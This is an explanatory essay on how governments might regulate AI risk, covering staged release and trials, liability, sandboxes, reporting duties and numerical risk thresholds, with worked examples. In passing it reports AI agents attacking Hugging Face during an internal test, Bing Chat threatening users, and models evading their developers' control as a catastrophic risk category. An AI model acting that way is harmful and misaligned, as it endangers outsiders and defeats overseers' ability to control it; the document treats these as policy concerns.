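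With b for the benefit in each period, d for the damage, μ for the probability of harm and δ for the weight on the second period, immediate adoption that people can reverse is worth

b − μd + δ × (1 − μ) × b.

With the earlier figures and equal weight on both periods, the expected net value of release is 10 − 16 + 8 = 2. A regulator who expects the system to do more harm than good should still release it, because the expected loss of 6 in the first period yields information worth 8 in the second. The regulator should keep the system off the market if nothing could be learned from releasing it.

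When adoption is irreversible, learning brings the decisions of optimists and pessimists closer together. Suppose one regulator puts the chance of harm at 12% and another at 13%. The expected damage is then 9.6 for the first and 10.4 for the second, against a benefit of 10. Without learning, the first would release the system to everyone and the second to nobody. If they can learn from the system's use, both should start with about half of the economy and expand if no harm appears.

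Whether to learn from testing or from use depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond over time. A generative AI system might discourage students by making their assessments unreliable, yet later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial would not measure either effect well. The case for learning from use is much weaker for AI help with biological weapons. Researchers can test parts of that risk with harmless substitutes, and a regulator who waited for evidence from real use might not get it until after an attack.

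Reversibility also differs between systems. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that anyone has been free to download. No regulator can withdraw a system that people can no longer control, so the 18 in the table is available only if the harm becomes visible before it is permanent.

### Testing on a limited group

A trial is an option between waiting and full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release a system to some users in the first period and decide in the second whether to release it to everyone else. Adding users makes the trial more likely to produce information, but each additional user raises that likelihood by less than the one before. These diminishing returns are the main difference from the Gans model, in which a trial with 1% of users has only a 1%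 chance of exposing a harmful system.

To see what difference it makes, suppose the chance that a trial reveals the truth is the square root of the share of people in it. A trial with 1% of people then has a 10% chance of success, and a trial with 25% has a 50% chance. Using the same figures as before, a trial with a share s of the population is worth

8 × √s − 6 × s,

since full information is worth 8 and exposing everyone costs 6. The best trial includes 44% of people and is worth about 2.7, compared with 2 for full release. If a tenth of the population were enough to reveal the truth for certain, a trial of that size would be worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4.

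#### Why not tax the harm?

Economists usually recommend making companies pay for the damage they cause. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions in advance, because companies then consider possible harm when they choose which technology to develop and adopt. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that making companies pay would work if developers and regulators held the same beliefs about the risk, but their model assumes that developers are more optimistic than regulators and that regulators cannot observe how optimistic they are.

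Suppose the regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20% and the developer thinks it is 5%. If the developer has to pay for any damage, it expects to pay 0.05 × 80 = 4 and to earn 10, so it releases the system to everyone, even though the regulator expects damage of 0.20 × 80 = 16.

Charging the regulator's estimate of 16 in advance stops the immediate full release, but the trial will still be too large. The developer thinks there is a 95% chance of earning 10 in the second period, so it values the information at 9.5 instead of 8 and would test the system on 63% of people instead of 44%. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs. Asking the developer would not help, because it would pay less tax if it pretended to be more pessimistic.

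Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows full release or limits the developer to a trial of a given size, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In their model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator knows nothing about the developer's beliefs. It also works when a developer could not afford to pay for a disaster, a problem that weakens any system of liability.

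However, the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will lead to trials that are too small and withdrawals that are too frequent. The rule settles who decides until the trial produces evidence, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over who is right about AI risk.

The model also depends on harm being proportional to the number of users. This is reasonable for bad medical advice, where a trial with 1% of patients exposes only that 1% to harm. It fails if one copy of an AI system, or one user, could cause the whole loss. A trial with 1% of users would then carry the full expected loss of 16, not 0.16. Even tests inside a company can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

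#### Sandboxes in practice

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a sandbox for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Authorities in the United States and Germany run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes too, while the United States has relied more on liability and existing consumer protection law.

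Developers sometimes limit a release without being told to. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that many people found this behaviour implausible when they first presented their model. The restricted release supports their claim that developers see some value in testing, but it does not show that developers choose the right amount. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) observe that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

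### Should governments wait to regulate?

A rule may also be hard to reverse, so opponents of early regulation can use option value too. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. Meanwhile, Rinehart points out, existing law still applies, including consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

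The strength of this argument depends on how easily a government can repeal a rule and how it learns whether the hazard is real. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year, and there is a 20% chance that the hazard it addresses is real, in which case the rule would prevent $8 billion of harm a year. The table shows expected net benefits over ten years, without discounting, in billions of dollars. In the middle column, officials find out within a year whether the hazard is real, whatever they do. In the last column, they find out only if companies have to give them information, either under the rule itself or under a separate reporting requirement that costs $50 million.

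| Choice today | Officials learn anyway | Officials learn only from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for a year, then decide | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| Adopt a rule that nobody can repeal | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adopt a rule and repeal it if the hazard is not real | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Require reports for a year, then decide | 12.55 | 12.55 |

Rinehart's advice is good if rules are permanent and evidence arrives by itself, since waiting is then worth 12.6 and the rule only 6. If the government can easily repeal the rule, adopting it now is slightly better than waiting. If evidence has to come from companies, doing nothing is the worst choice in the table, and the reporting requirement is worth more than twice as much.

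Severe early harm can outweigh the benefits of waiting. If a real hazard would cause $80 billion of harm in the first year alone, even the permanent rule would be worth $20.4 billion, compared with $12.6 billion for waiting. Rinehart says of existential risks that "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if people can still respond afterwards.

#### Building the capacity to act

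Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but not that they should simply wait. They call their alternative radical optionality. Governments would collect information and build expertise today so that they could regulate competently later. Among other things, Winter and Bullock recommend:

- reports to government on the most capable models, with less sensitive information published;
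- independent audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- more government testing of models and better security against theft;
- faster hiring of technical experts at higher pay.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of what such capacity is worth. A system is worth 18 if the regulator can withdraw it in time and 4 if the regulator cannot. If that difference depends only on whether officials can recognise the danger and act on it, society should be willing to pay up to 14 for that ability. If the ability costs less than 10, paying for it is also better than keeping the system off the market while researchers study it.

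Some of the measures look very cheap. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But they also argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost many times over. This argument goes too far, because a small chance of an effect of unknown size could justify any programme, including one that competes for the same scarce experts. A government still has to ask which measure would reduce the risk most for the next billion dollars.

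Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reports and tests are harder to abuse than powers to ban or seize a technology. This is a fair reply for the measures they list, although a reporting duty can expand over the years and become much more expensive.

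#### Demanding evidence first

California's governor defended his veto of SB 1047 by saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if a government refuses to require information until it has evidence of harm, it may never get that evidence, because companies hold much of it.

Existing evidence is likely to be incomplete for several reasons. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court. Researchers study effects that are easy to measure more than others. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A vehicle with a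 one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring risk assessments and incident reports. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules and propose 15 of them, such as registering models and publishing outlines of security measures.

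This leaves less disagreement than the slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. A requirement to register a model commits a government to very little, so it would not have to meet that standard. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, but this does not show that people who now ask for evidence about AI are doing the same.

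Their claim that process rules have little downside needs checking for each rule. Registration may take an afternoon, but setting up the quality management system in the EU's AI Act, which is also a process requirement, could be a heavy expense for a start-up. Reports are also useful only if somebody in government can understand them, so Casper and colleagues' proposals depend on the expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.

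### Fast technology and slow rules

The speed of AI progress adds to the disadvantages of waiting. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. If the trend continues, models will handle tasks about three times as long after a six-month trial, and ten times as long after a year's delay in making a rule.

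AI systems that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily proportionally more dangerous, but a trial provides evidence mainly about the system tested. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, each year without a disaster makes society more confident in a single technology. If developers replace each AI system with a much more capable one within months, society has to regain part of that confidence for each new system.

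The speed of AI progress is also an argument against fixed rules. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the limit would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to define which models a law covers, and suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. The drawback is that unelected officials would gain power over an important technology.

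Legislatures also find it hard to change course. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock cite this in arguing against a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The proposal would have prevented states from responding to new evidence and put no federal rule in place, though its supporters could describe it as a way of waiting. Someone who opposes permanent regulation because too little is known yet should oppose a permanent ban on regulating for the same reason.

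METR's work also shows why it matters who receives the information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A law requiring publication would run into the same problem. Confidential reports to a government agency could avoid it if the agency kept them secure.

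### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could impose and lift a restriction on AI within weeks. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it therefore had to disable both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

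If the two models brought benefits of $10 billion a year, the 19-day pause would have cost about $520 million. If the possible loss was $80 billion, the review would have needed at least a 0.65% chance of finding and preventing it to justify that cost. The dollar figures are invented, but they show why a short suspension needs much weaker evidence than a precautionary ban. The government lifted the controls, but that does not show that imposing them was a mistake, just as a negative medical test does not show that the doctor was wrong to order it.

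The order worked quickly because Anthropic still controlled access to the models. It would have achieved little against models that people had already downloaded. It was also much broader in practice than in its wording, and some of the harm may have continued after it ended, since customers who lose a service overnight have reason to look for another supplier or pay for a backup.

A government that can suspend a model by order, without passing a law, can also misuse that power. Winter and Bullock, writing two months earlier, left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cited a contract dispute in which they thought the Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic with powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But the same powers might be essential in a real emergency. If a suspension expired after a few weeks unless officials published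 their reasons, the government could still act almost as quickly, and the power would be harder to misuse.

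## Limits on acceptable AI risk

A government could set a risk threshold, announcing in advance how much risk from an AI model is too much. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to make it safer or keep it off the market, however useful or profitable it was. The government would then not have to weigh danger against benefits for every release, often while the developer is pressing for an answer. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have set such limits for decades.

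### Four kinds of threshold

In AI policy, "threshold" can refer to a probability of harm, a size of harm, a capability of the model, or the amount of computing power used to train it.

Describing a risk requires both the probability and the size of the harm. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1.1 billion of damage, and another has a 50% chance of causing $900 million. The expected loss is $1,100 for the first model and $450 million for the second, but a rule that covers only harms above $1 billion would apply only to the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore defines a risk threshold by both likelihood and severity.

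| What the threshold measures | Example | What someone has to know | How well it stands in for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | One in a billion per flight-hour | How often the harm would occur | Well, if the rule also specifies the harm |
| Size of harm | More than $1 billion of damage | How much damage one incident could do | Poorly on its own, because it leaves out likelihood |
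| Capability | The model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen | How the model performs in tests | Partly, because harm also depends on users and defences |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | The size of the model and of its training data | Weakly, though the figure is available before training |

Compute is the easiest to measure. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025. But a better training method can produce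 the same abilities with less compute, and models trained with equal compute can differ in how dangerous they are. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to decide which models need a closer look.

Capability is closer to harm, but developers' safety frameworks that rely on it mostly leave out how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make capability thresholds too strict, for instance if terrorists have no access to a model that could help them. Companies can also accept much more risk from one capability than from another without noticing, because they measure the two on different tests. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, which tests of a model's performance may not reveal.

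### Limits for aircraft and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, after a trial version in 1983, basing them on the dangers people already faced. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and one in 500 died of cancer, so the goals were roughly one in two million and one in 500,000 a year. The commission uses them mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety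 requirements, not as a test each plant must pass.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

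Suppose each of 1,000 people near a plant faces a yearly risk of death of five in 100,000, and a new safety system would cut it to one in 100,000. The system would prevent 0.04 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £80,000 a year. A system that costs £200,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator treats only costs above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator has to install the system if it costs up to £240,000 a year. Cost therefore matters when the risk is below the upper limit, though it counts for less than safety. When the risk is above the limit, the operator has to reduce it whatever the cost, or close the plant.

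Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can hold back innovation. The multiple of three in the example is invented, and a different choice could reverse the result.

### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues do not think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to directly determine whether a company may release a model. They recommend choosing a risk threshold first and using it to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards. The company would then test for those capabilities.

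In a hypothetical example, a government will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Intelligence agencies expect 20 groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. The acceptable increase in each group's chance of success is then about 0.001 ÷ 20, or one in 20,000. Specialists estimate which test result would correspond to that increase, and the developer has to add safeguards before a model reaches that result. If the safeguards stopped nine out of ten groups, two would remain, and the acceptable increase per group would rise to one in 2,000.

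The calculation shows why the capability threshold is where it is, what evidence should move it, and how uncertain it is. If the agencies can estimate only that between two and 200 groups would try, the acceptable increase could be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in 200,000.

The government also has to define which harms count and over what period. A one-year period would suit companies' planning, but it could exclude a weapon that takes several years to build. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover attacks by people using a model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they prefer to limit the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

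### Do AI rules state a probability?

None of the main AI texts gives a probability above which a risk is unacceptable.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's safety duties for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that each company chooses how much risk to accept. The company has to define this level in advance, using measurable tiers based on capabilities, and should release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow this procedure and choose very different levels, but neither should relax its level just before a launch.

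California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed behaviours, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing this risk, but it does not prohibit models that pose it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a numerical promise than a promise to act "as appropriate".

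A draft federal bill would use the same harm thresholds to decide when the government could block a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June, Anthropic had proposed letting governments block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". That proposal covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

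| Text | Size of harm | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Company decides | Company decides | Company should not release the model |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Company publishes how it manages the risk |
| Draft federal bill, as reported | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Government can seek to block the model |

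Words such as "material" and "imminent" imply a probability threshold without specifying it. One judge might call a disaster imminent if it has a 5% chance of happening this year, while another might require it to be more likely than not within weeks. A model that helps someone build a weapon over three years might not pose an imminent risk until the weapon is nearly ready.

The draft also allows costs to count against blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. His objection is somewhat overstated, since the department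 would first have to prove a serious risk. Still, the draft is more lenient than the British nuclear rule, under which no cost can justify a risk above the upper limit.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's risk threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. He also defended a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model could be abused. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that weighing harms against benefits suits ordinary workplace dangers but not irreversible mistakes, and wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company has said it will revise the draft.

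### Whose estimate counts?

Even a precise limit is hard to enforce if people disagree about the size of the risk. The table compares the British nuclear limits with three median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022. Each estimate is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100 to give an annual risk. The comparison is only an illustration, because the British limits apply to a single plant while the estimates cover all AI.

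| Who answered | Risk by 2100 | Risk per year | Result under the British limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 | Reduce as far as reasonably practicable |
| College graduates, "1 in X" format | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 2.3 billion | Broadly acceptable |

The three groups would put the same technology in three different categories. A company that needed an estimate below the limit could probably find an expert to provide one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies could ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient total. Regulators could also check the estimates, but companies hold most of the expertise and data they would need.

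Testing alone cannot verify very low limits on failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure, because a system that fails once in a million uses has about a 5% chance of completing that many without one (0.999999^3,000,000). An aircraft maker would need three billion flight-hours without a failure to verify the aviation limit this way. Engineers instead estimate an aircraft's failure rate by combining the rates of its parts, as they do for reactors, but nobody has such rates for a model that might evade human control.

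### The benefits behind the number

Whoever sets a fixed limit has to decide how much danger the technology is worth, even though the limit appears to avoid any weighing of benefits. Suppose the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in 10,000 a year. A medical AI system with twice that risk would cause an average of 0.2 deaths a year and could not be sold, even if it helped doctors save 500 patients a year. An AI toy just under the limit could be sold, although it would cause an average of almost 0.1 deaths a year and save nobody.

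Regulators could set higher risk limits for more useful technologies. Shipping regulators have tried to do this systematically. They used airlines' revenue to measure the benefit of air travel, divided it by the number of deaths air travel causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

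Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many set the limit on risk to an individual at one in a million a year, but they agree much less about disasters. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences in benefits are unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

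A limit on individual risk also does not distinguish between scattered deaths and a single catastrophe. If everyone in the world faced a yearly risk of one in a million, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that all eight billion people die together. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and an AI regulator would need to do the same.

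### Many models, each below the limit

Suppose a regulator allows each model a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. With 100 models whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, even though every developer obeys the rule.

Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. If each release is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points of risk, 20 releases can add two percentage points, and the developer of the 20th will treat the risk from the first 19 as normal. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog that does not notice the water getting hotter. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

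The problem is worse when models can replace one another. If ten models would each help a criminal carry out the same attack, removing one still leaves the criminal nine to use. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, although the ten together created the danger.

A cap on total risk would solve this in principle. The US regulator of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. However, that limit applies to each launch and does not restrict the number of launches. A government that capped total AI risk at 1% a year could allow ten developers 0.1% each, but it would have to reduce their shares when an eleventh arrived. It could not enforce the cap against developers abroad without an international agreement.

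### The case for stating a limit anyway

Defenders of risk thresholds reply that a company still has to judge whether the benefits justify the risk, even if it refuses to state a limit. A company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon, whether or not it has calculated the figure. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily examine this choice when companies leave it implicit in their safeguards. If a company publishes a limit of 0.01% and later changes it to 0.1%, everyone can see that it has weakened its standard, whereas a company that promises to avoid "severe" risk can change what it means by "severe" without telling anyone.

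Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending heavily on a model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the limit doesn't prescribe how to meet it. These are good reasons to publish a limit even when nobody can enforce it precisely.

If a rule requires only a developer's best estimate of the risk to be below the limit, the developer can take advantage of uncertainty by choosing optimistic assumptions. Requiring the top of the credible range to be below the limit makes uncertainty count against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better studies. This could work for cyberattacks, where research can narrow the range. For loss of control, no available study could bring the top of the range low enough, so the rule would amount to a ban, as under the strong precautionary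 principle.

Shifting the burden helps only if someone independent checks the results. Under the leaked federal draft, outside evaluators would assess companies' models, but the evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, warns that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A numerical limit would make that competition more damaging, because a company could choose the evaluator with the lowest risk estimate.

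Koessler and colleagues propose a milder use of risk thresholds while risk estimates remain poor. A developer whose estimate exceeded the limit would have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for further tests, perhaps by outsiders. A rough estimate is good enough for this, since a false alarm would delay the developer and cost it some money but would not permanently keep a safe model off the market.
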